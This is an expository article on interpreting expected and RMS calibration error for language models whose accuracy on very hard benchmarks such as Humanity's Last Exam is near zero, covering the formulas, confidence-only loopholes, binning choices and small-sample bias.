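# Interpreting calibration metrics when model accuracy is near zero

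## What calibration error measures, and how very hard exams report it

Calibration is how closely someone's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Meteorologists have long judged rain forecasts this way, and researchers now do the same with large language models. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gives each answer a 70% chance of being right. If seven answers are right, the model is well calibrated on those ten questions. If only two are right, it is overconfident, and if all ten are right, it is underconfident.

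A calibration error summarizes many such comparisons as one number from 0 (a perfect match) to 100 (the worst possible result). On exams whose makers sought out questions that models fail, the error has often been above 80. People commonly take this to mean that the models are severely overconfident, but whether that is correct depends on what the error is calculated from.

### From single answers to one number

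*Stated confidence* is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that a model gives of its answer being right when prompted for one. *Accuracy* is the share of answers that the grader marks correct. The grader is usually a second language model that compares each answer with an official key. The *confidence gap* is mean stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points. It is positive when the model is overconfident on average and negative when it is underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, calls this quantity the "calibration gap".

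Accurate models are not always well calibrated, and the most accurate model on ConfidenceBench was not the best calibrated. A model can also have a confidence gap of zero while knowing very little about the subject, for example if it gets 3% of an exam right and states 3% confidence in every answer.

The confidence gap can hide errors because those in opposite directions cancel. If a model assigns 90% confidence to fifty answers and 10% to fifty others, and gets half of each group right, its mean confidence and accuracy are both 50%. The gap is zero, even though the stated confidence is off by 40 percentage points in each group. Checking answers one at a time doesn't help either, because a single answer can't be 70% right. The usual remedy is to sort the answers into *bins*, groups with similar stated confidence, and compare mean confidence with accuracy inside each bin.

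Let $N$ be the number of answers and $n_b$ the number in bin $b$, with $c_b$ the mean stated confidence in that bin and $a_b$ its accuracy. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average size of the difference between the two, with each bin counting in proportion to the answers it holds:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|c_b - a_b|$$

The *RMS calibration error* (for root mean square) squares the differences before averaging them and takes the square root at the end, so that large differences count for more:

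$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(c_b - a_b)^2}$$

Here is an invented case with 100 answers in three bins.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49% | 20 | 8 | 30% | 40% | −10 |
| 50–79% | 30 | 15 | 60% | 50% | +10 |
| 80–100% | 50 | 30 | 90% | 60% | +30 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20 points. For the RMS calibration error, the weighted squares sum to 0.2 × 100 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.5 × 900 = 500, and the square root of 500 is about 22.4 points. Mean confidence over all 100 answers is 69% and accuracy is 53%, so the confidence gap is 16 points. It is smaller than the other two metrics because the underconfident first bin offsets part of the overconfidence in the other two bins.

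The absolute value of the confidence gap never exceeds the ECE, and the ECE never exceeds the RMS calibration error. All three are equal when every bin is off by the same amount in the same direction.

A recent mathematics experiment comes close to that situation. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, and state a probability for each. An audit left 87 usable problems. The model gave these a mean probability of 61.7% and solved nine (10.3%).

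The researchers used five bins. The lowest, from 50 to 59%, held 42 problems with a mean stated probability of 52.5%, and the model solved two of them. The bin from 80 to 89% held eight problems with a mean of 82.5%, and the model solved three. The top bin held one problem, rated at 90%, which the model did not solve. The ECE is 51.3 points, the average difference between stated probability and the share of problems solved, weighted by bin size. It is almost equal to the confidence gap because the model was overconfident in all five bins. The RMS calibration error, which squares the same differences before averaging and then takes the square root, is about 51.7.

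Two features of this design limit the comparison with an ordinary exam. The model gave its probabilities before it attempted the problems, so they are forecasts rather than judgements of finished answers. The list also included only problems that the model rated at 50% or more, so the data could not contain stated confidence below 50%.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The main example of high calibration error at very low accuracy is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), released in 2025 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, and the data company Scale AI. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. Contributors competed for a $500,000 prize pool. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest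 need a short exact answer, such as the number of paired tendons attached to a particular small bone in hummingbirds. Mathematics is the largest subject, at 41%. The organisers accepted a question only after leading models of the time had failed it, so low scores partly result from the design.

The model receives each question with an instruction to write an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100%. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, then extracts the final answer and the confidence, and decides whether the answer matches the answer key. Each question therefore yields a confidence and a verdict, such as 85% and "wrong". From these pairs the organisers compute accuracy and an RMS calibration error, using code that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had published with PixMix, a 2022 method for training image classifiers.

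The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors, listed as the HLE Contributors Consortium, reported the results in *Nature* in January 2026, under the title *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The paper's main table covers five models released before the exam and three released after it.

| Model | RMS calibration error (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
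| GPT-4o | 89 | 2.7 ± 0.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88 | 4.6 ± 0.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 | 4.1 ± 0.8 |
| o1 | 83 | 8.0 ± 1.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (after release) | 75 | 7.8 ± 1.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 (text-only questions) | 73 | 8.5 ± 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (after release) | 72 | 21.6 ± 1.6 |
| GPT-5 (after release) | 50 | 25.3 ± 1.7 |

GPT-4o answered about 68 of 2,500 questions correctly, and o1 about 200. A calibration error of 89 with an accuracy of 2.7% means that GPT-4o's confidence was very high on answers that the grader almost always marked wrong.

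### What the authors concluded

Phan and colleagues reasoned that a model doing this badly ought to report its uncertainty. They described confident wrong answers as "indicative of confabulation/hallucination", meaning that a model produces a plausible invention where it lacks knowledge. Scale Labs' public ranking page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, makes the stronger claim that calibration errors above 80% with accuracy below 10% are "strong evidence for confabulation/hallucination in all measured models". The milder *Nature* version drops both words from its passage on calibration and its table caption, but still says that models fail to recognise when questions exceed their capabilities.

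There are good reasons for this reading. The confidence scale goes down to zero, and the instruction allows a model to write 5%. If a person wrote "90% sure" beside most answers on an exam in an unfamiliar subject and scored 3%, any examiner would think them overconfident. Misplaced confidence, whatever its cause, also does the same harm to someone who relies on a model's answers.

Still, a high calibration error does not by itself establish confabulation. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its marked accuracy, while confabulation concerns how the model arrived at its answers. Inferring confabulation from this gap requires assuming that the stated percentage reflects some assessment by the model of its own answer, and that the answers marked wrong are wrong. Calling the model overconfident in general also requires assuming that it behaves the same way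 on questions that weren't selected for difficulty. None of these assumptions is absurd, but any of them could be false and the calibration error would be just as high.

Phan and colleagues warn that small changes in accuracy near zero are weak evidence of progress on HLE. Models score above zero partly through noise, since the same model can fail a question on one run and answer it correctly on the next, and some guesses on multiple-choice questions are lucky. They left such questions in the exam. The margins in the table support their warning. For example, GPT-4o's accuracy of 2.7 ± 0.6% ranges from 2.1 to 3.3%, which includes the 3.0% they recorded for xAI's Grok 2. Scale Labs likewise told readers not to rank one model above another when their confidence intervals overlap.

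The caution is about accuracy, and no similar caution accompanies the calibration errors. The table reports calibration errors as whole numbers without the margins it gives for accuracy, so a reader cannot tell from the table whether 84 and 88 differ by more than chance.

### Where the scores stand in late 2026

Leading models gained 30 percentage points on HLE in a single year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. In Scale Labs' ranking as of late November 2026, the top model had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39.

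The next two entries show that models can be right about equally often on the same questions and still differ widely in calibration error. The second model had an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20. The third, which the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* identifies as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had an accuracy of 46.4% and a calibration error of 51. Most of that 31-point difference must come from how the models state their confidence.

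Calibration errors vary much less at the bottom of the ranking. All 22 entries with an accuracy below 10% have errors between 69 and 89, while those above 40% have errors between 20 and 51. Stronger models may be better at estimating whether their answers are right. The difference in accuracy could also explain the pattern, because a model with half its answers right has less room to be overconfident than a model with almost none right, whatever confidence it states. The ranking alone doesn't show how much each explanation contributes.

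On September 17, 2026, the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a continually revised offshoot of the original exam. The organisers had spent a year correcting it with internal checks and advice from outside experts, and had replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a reserve set. Scores and calibration errors on HLE-Rolling and on the original 2,500 questions are therefore results from different exams.

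Near-zero accuracy now occurs mainly in weaker models and on newer tests, where it may not last long. *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) reported that leading models scored under 1% and humans 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0% on ProgramBench, a programming test from Meta, Stanford and Harvard, when it launched, according to Frontier AI Pulse's *ProgramBench Coding Benchmark Crushes Frontier LLMs at 0%*. Given how quickly scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose, that result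 may be out of date.

On the hard tests with scores from autumn 2026, the best models mostly score somewhat above the low single digits. The lowest leading score is on a tax test in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* series, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 passes 10.8% of attempts. The test has 50 professional assignments, and an attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the marking scheme. Other strong models do score in the low single digits there, with GPT-6 Astra passing 4.8% of attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol 4%. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report a best score of 12% on *GDPx*, a test that ranges from chip design to law. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* reports a best pass rate of 15.8% and a runner-up at 7.9% on MBABench 2.0, where agents build financial models in spreadsheets.

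These rankings largely omit calibration. Snorkel AI lists pass rates and similar scores, and Surge AI's tax ranking gives one pass rate per model. Scale Labs' other tests include the Remote Labor Index of paid freelance work, where the best model reached 21.25% in October, but the overview of these tests has no calibration column either. Part of the reason may be that it is more obvious how to attach a confidence percentage to an exam answer than to a finished tax return or spreadsheet. The lower half of the HLE ranking remains the richest source of published calibration errors at accuracies of a few per cent, and most discussion of such numbers draws on it.

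Even the accuracy in such a comparison can mislead. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an expert audit of six physics benchmarks that found flaws in the materials and grading of every one. The reported accuracy on one benchmark was 32.29%. On the questions the experts retained from that benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got over 87%. The two figures cover different sets of questions, so the second does not simply replace the first. But with the same answers, a model that stated 85% confidence throughout would be overconfident by 53 points if its accuracy were taken as 32%, and slightly underconfident if it were taken as 87%.

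A high calibration error on a very hard exam therefore leaves open how much of the error comes from the model and how much comes from the way people chose the questions, wrote the answer key, asked for the model's confidence and calculated the result.

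## Work out what the score can say when nearly every answer is wrong

When accuracy is close to zero in every bin, subtracting it from stated confidence changes very little, so the result is roughly the stated confidence.

### How the two formulas simplify

Take an exam on which a model is overconfident in every bin, so that $c_b$ is never below $a_b$. The absolute value signs in the ECE then make no difference, and the sum splits into two averages:

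$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(c_b - a_b) = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}c_b - \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}a_b = C - A$$

Here $C$ is mean stated confidence over all the answers and $A$ is overall accuracy, so the ECE is the confidence gap. It doesn't depend on how the answers are binned, so ten bins give the same ECE as a hundred, provided that no bin in either case is underconfident.

A few underconfident bins hardly matter when accuracy is low. The size of the difference in any bin is at least $c_b - a_b$ and at most $c_b + a_b$, and averaging over the bins gives

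$$C - A \;\le\; \text{ECE} \;\le\; C + A$$

GPT-4o had an accuracy of 2.7% on HLE, so its ECE must be within 2.7 percentage points of its mean stated confidence, no matter how the answers are binned. If accuracy were exactly zero, ECE would equal mean stated confidence.

HLE uses the RMS calibration error, which needs one more term. Write $d_b$ for the difference $c_b - a_b$. The average of a set of squares equals the square of their average plus their variance, so

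$$\text{RMS}^2 = (C - A)^2 + \text{Var}(d_b)$$

where each bin counts in proportion to the answers it holds. This is true at any accuracy. In the invented three-bin case above, the confidence gap was 16 points and the weighted squares came to 500. The gap accounts for 16² = 256 of that, and the other 244 comes from the gap being uneven across the bins.

At zero accuracy, $d_b$ equals $c_b$, so the RMS calibration error depends only on the mean and spread of stated confidence. Suppose two models get every answer wrong and both average 50% confidence. If one states 50% every time, its RMS calibration error is 50. If the other states 0% on half its answers and 100% on the rest, its error is about 71. The ECE is 50 for both. The spread matters less when the average is high, because confidence cannot go above 100%. With a mean of 90% and no right answers, the RMS calibration error is between 90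 and about 95.

Other metrics have the same limitation. If every answer is wrong, only the confidence varies between answers, so any score calculated from confidence and outcomes depends only on the confidences. The Brier score, for example, becomes the average squared confidence.

Low accuracy also means that any large calibration error must be overconfidence. At 3% accuracy, for example, the confidence gap can only range from −3 to +97 points. Any habit that adds noise to the stated numbers, such as writing a round 80% when in doubt, shows up as overconfidence. On a very easy exam, the same noise shows up as underconfidence. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, point out that high accuracy often masks overconfidence. A model that writes 95% beside every answer looks well calibrated wherever it gets 95% right.

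A model's overconfidence is easier to interpret when compared with the maximum possible at its accuracy. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) covers instruction-tuned models that got between 16 and 29% right on MMLU-Pro, a ten-choice test of general knowledge. Their mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. The largest possible gap at those accuracies is 71 to 84 points, so these models were close to the maximum. The paper reports the signed gap alongside the ECE, which is good practice because the ECE alone doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

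### Scoring zero without knowing which answers are right

The simplified formulas also show how a model can score well. The table below compares models on an invented exam of 200 questions. Each model gets six right, an accuracy of 3%, and the models differ only in their stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Mean confidence | ECE | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 90% | 87 | 87 |
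| 100% on half and 0% on half, with three right in each half | 50% | 50 | 69 |
| 50% on every answer | 50% | 47 | 47 |
| 0% on every answer | 0% | 3 | 3 |
| 3% on every answer | 3% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% on the six right answers, 80% on the 194 wrong ones | 81% | 78 | 79 |

The model that gives 3% confidence to every answer gets a perfect score. Its confidence gives readers reason to distrust every answer, but doesn't help them find the six worth keeping. The model in the last row has one of the worst scores, yet a reader could find all six by looking for 100%. The bad score is accurate, because 80% is a terrible estimate for 194 wrong answers. But calibration error measures only how far off the estimates are, so ranking by it puts the first model far ahead, even though only the second separates right answers from wrong ones. That ability is called discrimination, and it needs its own measure.

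Statisticians and machine learning researchers know this loophole well. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, describes an "absurd" modification that replaces a model's top probability on every item with the model's overall accuracy. This reduces the ECE to zero and leaves accuracy unchanged, but it discards all the information the original probabilities gave about individual items.

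Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove more generally that replacing every confidence in a list with the list's average never increases the error, whichever answers turn out to be right. This holds for all the calibration measures then in use. For the ECE and the RMS calibration error, it holds because every answer has the same confidence after the replacement and falls in the same bin, so both errors equal the size of the confidence gap, and neither can be smaller than that. Lowering the average to the model's accuracy then removes the remaining error.

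In an example from Hartline and colleagues, each event has a different true probability between one third and two thirds. One forecaster knows and reports each probability, while another always reports 50%. If only identical forecasts share a bin, the first forecaster's ECE is at least 33 points, because each of their bins holds one forecast and its event either happens or doesn't. The second forecaster's error shrinks towards zero as the events accumulate. Wide bins would make this less extreme, but forecasters would still have an incentive to report an average. Hartline and colleagues instead propose a measure on which reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected error.

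A model doesn't have to give every answer the same confidence to lower its ECE. If it is overconfident in every bin, lowering every confidence by ten points lowers its ECE by ten points, as long as no bin's average confidence drops below its accuracy. The answers and their order from most to least confident stay the same. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes methods that lowered ECE in roughly this way, by reducing confidence on all questions alike, which moved average confidence closer to accuracy.

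Training can have a similar result. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B with a reward that penalised badly calibrated confidence. The ECE fell during training, but the model got no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It had mostly switched from one set of frequently used high confidence values to another. After training, its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, although the share of problems it solved was 39.1% lower.

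Lower confidence is still better than exaggerated confidence for anyone who might otherwise believe the answers. But it isn't evidence that the model has learned which of its answers are likely to be wrong, and two confidence signals with the same ECE can differ a lot in how well they show this. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three signals whose ECEs were all around 4 points and statistically indistinguishable. Resolution, a standard measure of how strongly accuracy varies with confidence, was more than twice as high for one of them as for the confidence the model stated in words.

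### Why errors bunch together at the bottom of the HLE ranking

The calibration errors at the bottom of the Scale Labs ranking fall in a narrow range, from 69 to 89, because these models all tend to report high confidence. Low accuracy alone would not force the errors into that range, since a model at 3% accuracy could have an error anywhere from zero to about 97.

Accuracy contributes very little to the differences in calibration error at this end of the ranking. One entry has an accuracy of 2.72% and another 5.40%, yet both have a calibration error of 89. If a model's accuracy rose from 2.7% to 5.4% and it kept stating the same high confidence, its calibration error would fall by less than three points. The gap between a weak model with an error of 69 and another with 89 mostly reflects how high each one's stated confidence tends to be.

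Further up, two entries have nearly equal accuracy but very different calibration errors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has an accuracy of 21.64% and a calibration error of 72, while OpenAI's o3 has an accuracy of 20.32% and a calibration error of 34. Here too, stated confidence must account for nearly all of the difference in calibration error. At first glance, o3 seems to have begun expressing uncertainty about questions it can't answer. Researchers at Scale AI looked into this possibility as soon as the result came in.

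### Scale's study of o3 and o4-mini

Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, tested whether OpenAI's then-newest reasoning models were better calibrated than their predecessors. The models are old now, but the study is still one of the most useful on this subject because it gives mean stated confidence, which the public ranking leaves out. It also includes a baseline, for which the researchers kept each model's answers, replaced each stated confidence with a random number between 0 and 100, and recalculated the calibration error.

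| Model | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3 | 55 | 34 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 18.1 | 77 | 57 | 39 |
| o3-mini (text-only questions) | 13.4 | 96 | 80 | 42 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 93 | 83 | 45 |

In every row the calibration error is close to the confidence gap (mean confidence minus accuracy), as the formulas predict. For the last three models it is about two or three points below the gap. A true RMS error can't be smaller than the gap, so the cause is probably in the code. Between o1 and o3 the gap fell by about 50 points, 12 from higher accuracy and 38 from lower mean confidence.

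o1 wrote a high number beside most of its answers, whereas o3's numbers were spread almost evenly over the whole scale. That could mean o3 was telling easy questions from hard ones, or it could mean the numbers were close to arbitrary. The baseline favours the second explanation, as o3's error of 34 was not significantly better than the 36 it would have got from random numbers.

The other three models did significantly worse than random, which is less damning than it sounds. Random numbers between 0 and 100 average 50, which is much closer to an accuracy of 8% than o1's average of 93 is. The model in the last row of the invented table would also do much worse than random numbers, even though its confidence picks out every right answer. Writing the same number beside every answer can also easily beat random numbers. By the formulas above, o3 would have had an error of about 30 if it had written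 50% every time, and about 20 if it had written 0%.

A better test is whether accuracy rises with confidence. Han and colleagues also plotted this, sorting the answers into ten confidence bins of equal width and marking each bin's accuracy with an error bar, and saw no strong relationship. If the curve is flat, answers with 90% confidence are right about as often as answers with 20%, and the calibration error alone doesn't show this. They concluded that o3's error was lower because its confidence was spread more evenly, and warned that on a test where most models score low, a model can reduce its error just by stating lower confidence on average.

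Later work has found flat curves elsewhere. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy in instruction-tuned models answering science questions. Newer models vary in how much of the confidence scale they use. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models that answer questions as agents, GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers between 90 and 100% confidence, while Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its answers more widely. When nearly all answers fall in one bin, there is no curve, and the calibration error is the confidence gap, whatever the accuracy.

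Han and colleagues also tested whether o3 was unsure of everything by giving the four models GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems. All four got more than 96% right, so a well-calibrated model should be confident on almost every problem. o1 and o3-mini averaged 100% confidence and o4-mini 99%, with calibration errors of 3 or 4. o3 averaged only 84% and had an error of 24. This was by far the highest error of the four, although o3 had the lowest on the very hard exam, as one would expect from a model that gives lower confidence everywhere.

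The researchers read through o3's outputs but could not tell what caused its low confidence scores. They then changed the prompt to require an explanation of the confidence score as well as the answer. o3 gave no reasons, but it stopped giving scores between 0 and 50%. Its mean confidence rose to 90%, and its calibration error fell from 24 to 9. Its accuracy barely changed (96.7% before, 96.9% after), and the other models' calibration errors did not change.

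Adding a sentence to the instructions raised o3's mean confidence by six points and cut its calibration error by 15 points, more than half, without changing what the model could do. The error fell by more than the mean confidence rose because of the variance term. Under the first prompt, o3's mean confidence was 12.7 points below its accuracy. The square of that gap is about 161, while the squared calibration error was 24² = 576. If the published figures are roughly right, the average gap accounted for less than a third of the squared error, and variation in the gap accounted for the rest. A few very low confidence scores had caused much of the error, and the new prompt removed them.

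All four models were less confident on HLE than on GSM8K, so their confidence responded to difficulty, which is some evidence that the numbers were not arbitrary. Confidence fell by 29 points for o3, 22 for o4-mini, 7 for o1 and 4 for o3-mini. Accuracy fell by between 76 and 88 points, so even o3's confidence fell much too little. I would not read too much into the exact sizes, because Han and colleagues used one fixed prompt on HLE, and a small change of prompt had altered o3's results on GSM8K. They noted that asking each question many times and measuring how often the answers agree might give better-calibrated confidence, but estimated that this would take 100 times as much computing. They also did not test questions of middling difficulty, where a model's confidence has room to be either too high or too low.

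### Whether a high error shows hallucination

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that calibration error "is not a proper hallucination metric", because it only measures how well a model estimates the chance that an answer it has already given is right. They grant that a high error may loosely indicate hallucination, as Phan and colleagues had written about HLE.

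A model that gets every answer wrong and states 0% confidence in each answer hallucinates all the time, yet its calibration error is zero. If it instead got every answer right and still stated 0% confidence, it would never hallucinate, but its calibration error would be 100.

Both cases are arithmetically correct, and they show that calibration error alone doesn't track the rate of false answers. They are a weaker objection to what Phan and colleagues wrote, which was about high calibration error together with low accuracy. Neither case has that combination. The first has no calibration error, and the second is impossible for a model with 3% accuracy. If the marking was right, Phan and colleagues had good grounds for saying that the models gave wrong answers with high confidence.

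Whether to call that hallucination depends on the definition. Kalai and colleagues count any plausible falsehood as a hallucination, whatever confidence comes with it. On that definition, a model that answers every question and gets 3% right hallucinates 97% of the time, regardless of its calibration error. If it kept the same answers but lowered its confidence from 90% to 5% throughout, its calibration error would fall from 87 to 2 percentage points, and it would hallucinate just as often. Someone who reserves the word for *confident* falsehoods would say that hallucination had almost vanished. Kalai and colleagues resist this narrower definition because some users ignore low-confidence warnings, and it may be better to withhold the answer from them.

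Scale Labs' stronger claim about confabulation is harder to defend, because the score doesn't distinguish invented answers from other wrong answers. If one model makes up the number of tendons attached to a hummingbird's bone and another drops a minus sign on the last line of a long proof, both answers are marked wrong, and at 90% confidence both add the same amount to the calibration error.

Kalai and colleagues also argue that developers who train models to do well on most tests encourage them to guess. Like most tests of language models, HLE gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing is always at least as good as declining. That may be why a model answers questions it has almost no chance of getting right, but it doesn't explain why the same model reports 90% confidence in the guess. HLE asks for confidence separately, so a model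 could guess and report 3% without losing any accuracy.

Their remedy is to put a confidence target in the instructions. For example, the model is told to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, because a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine, and "I don't know" earns nothing. In general, a target $t$ comes with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, so answering has a positive expected score exactly when the chance of being right is above $t$.

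These rules change the ranking of the models in the invented exam if each model acts on its stated confidence. The model that writes 3% throughout declines all 200 questions and scores zero. The one that writes 100% on its six right answers and 80% on the others answers only those six and scores six points, although its calibration error was 79 and the first model's was zero. A model that wrote 95% throughout would answer all 200 questions, get six right, and score −1,740. The assumption that models act on their stated confidence is the weak point, because a model may write 80% and answer anyway, or write 95% and decline. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models behave consistently with such targets.

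## Check the binning and the code

Two programs can calculate different values of the ECE or the RMS calibration error from the same answers, because the formulas don't specify how to form the bins. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) notes this ambiguity in the original account of the ECE. The choice of bins barely changes the result for a hugely overconfident model, but a mistake in the code can change it a lot, especially on a small test.

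### Equal-width and equal-size bins

Equal-width bins divide the confidence scale into equal intervals, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%. Equal-size bins hold equal numbers of answers. A program sorts the answers by confidence, then puts the lowest hundred, say, in one bin, the next hundred in another, and so on. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, call 15 equal-width bins the most popular choice. *AugMix* (2019), an earlier paper by Hendrycks and colleagues on image classifiers, used bins of 100 predictions.

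Both schemes suit classifiers whose confidence can take any value, such as 87.31%, but language models mostly write round numbers. Suppose a model gives 2,500 answers and states 85% confidence on 100 of them, 95% on 2,000 and 100% on 400. With 15 equal-width bins, 13 are empty, and the top bin combines the 95% and 100% answers.

With bins of 100 answers, those at 85% confidence fill one bin, those at 95% fill twenty and those at 100% fill four. The order of the file or the sorting routine determines which of the 95% answers go into which of the twenty bins, because the formula doesn't specify it. If 3% of these answers are right, the accuracies of the twenty bins will differ by chance, typically by 1.7 percentage points either side of 3%, and the RMS calibration error counts that scatter as miscalibration.

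Making one bin for each distinct number the model writes avoids mixing different confidences or splitting identical ones. This example would have three bins. The drawback is that rare values get bins with few answers. If a model writes 73% only once, it makes sense to pool that answer with neighbouring bins.

Software packages compute ECE with different defaults. The function in lm-polygraph (`lm_polygraph.ue_metrics.ece`), a library for measuring language models' uncertainty, uses 20 bins, while the one in mapie, a more general library for uncertainty in machine learning, uses 50. lm-polygraph also has a setting, off by default, that rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. After rescaling, a model that only gave confidences between 85% and 95% would appear to have used the whole scale. A published ECE is therefore hard to reproduce unless the publisher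 reports the number of bins, their type and any rescaling.

### Why a perfectly calibrated model scores above zero

Suppose a model states 5% on every answer, and every answer really does have a 5% chance of being right. A bin of 100 answers should contain five right ones, but by luck it will often contain three or seven. The standard deviation of the bin's accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{100}} \approx 0.022$$

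or 2.2 percentage points. Squaring makes every chance difference positive, so differences in opposite directions don't cancel, and the RMS calibration error comes out at about 2.2 even though the model is perfectly calibrated. Statisticians call such a systematic error in an estimate *bias*.

Larger bins reduce the noise. With all 2,500 answers in one bin, the typical error for this model would be 0.4 points. A longer exam doesn't help if each bin still holds 100 answers, because the new bins are as noisy as the old ones.

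If the true error is $E$, the expected squared result is roughly $E^2$ plus the average variance of the bins' accuracies. The table gives the typical result, calculated from this formula, for a model that gets 5% right and is overconfident by the same amount throughout.

| True confidence gap | 2,500 answers in bins of 100 | 200 answers in 15 equally full bins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 6.3 |
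| 5 | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| 20 | 20.1 | 20.9 |
| 85 | 85.0 | 85.2 |

When confidence exceeds accuracy by 85 points, noise in bins of 100 adds about 0.03 points. Bins with more correct answers than expected shrink the gap about as much as bins with fewer widen it, so most of the noise cancels. The ECE isn't biased at all here, since it equals the confidence gap whenever every bin is overconfident. Binning noise therefore can't explain a calibration error in the eighties, but it can account for all of an error of 5 or 6 points on a 200-question test.

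Roelofs and colleagues measured this bias by simulation. They invented a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences followed the same distribution as a real image classifier's, drew 200 predictions from it and calculated the error with 15 equal-width bins. They repeated this a million times, and the calculated error was systematically well above zero. Among several simulated models, the bias was largest for perfectly calibrated ones, as the table suggests. Equal-size bins gave less biased results than equal-width bins.

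The noise grows as accuracy rises from near zero towards 50%. In bins of 100, a perfectly calibrated model at 50% accuracy would have a typical RMS error of 5 points. That is still small compared with the calibration errors at the top of Scale Labs' HLE ranking. The second-placed model has an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20 points. If its accuracy is similar in every bin, removing the noise would lower the error only to about 19.4 points.

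Binning can also make the measured error too low. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, the binned error cannot exceed the true error, because overconfidence and underconfidence inside the same bin cancel. They tested an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, after adjusting its confidence. With 15 bins they measured a calibration error of about 2 points, but with finer bins they found it was at least twice that.

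This cancellation is negligible when a model gets almost every exam question wrong, because there is hardly any underconfidence to cancel the overconfidence. Wide bins still average out a little variation in confidence. With ten equal-width bins, the confidences inside a bin can have a standard deviation of at most 5 points, which would change the RMS error by less than 0.2 points at a gap of 85.

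### Corrections for small samples

Kumar and colleagues recommend a correction from weather forecasting, which subtracts an estimate of the noise from each bin's squared difference:

$$\widehat{E}^2 = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left[(c_b - a_b)^2 - \frac{a_b(1-a_b)}{n_b - 1}\right]$$

For a bin of 100 answers at 5% accuracy, the subtracted term is the square of about 2.2 points, the bias calculated above. In a bin with no right answers, the term is zero. The correction therefore barely changes a score in the eighties. For a well-calibrated model, the whole sum can be negative, which means there is no measurable miscalibration in the data.

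The correction helps most when there are many bins. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of answers needed for a reliable estimate grows in proportion to the number of bins without the correction, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of bins with it. Going from 25 bins to 100 would therefore multiply the number of answers needed by four without the correction and by two with it. They also tested both estimates on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. They drew samples of various sizes from 7,000 labelled examples and compared each estimate with the calibration error on all 7,000. The corrected estimate was closer, especially with small samples or many bins.

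They assume a model that can output only a limited set of probabilities. They had to round an image classifier's outputs to meet this assumption, but a language model that writes whole percentages already meets it. With one bin per distinct percentage, overconfidence at one percentage can't cancel underconfidence at another, and the correction deals with most of the noise.

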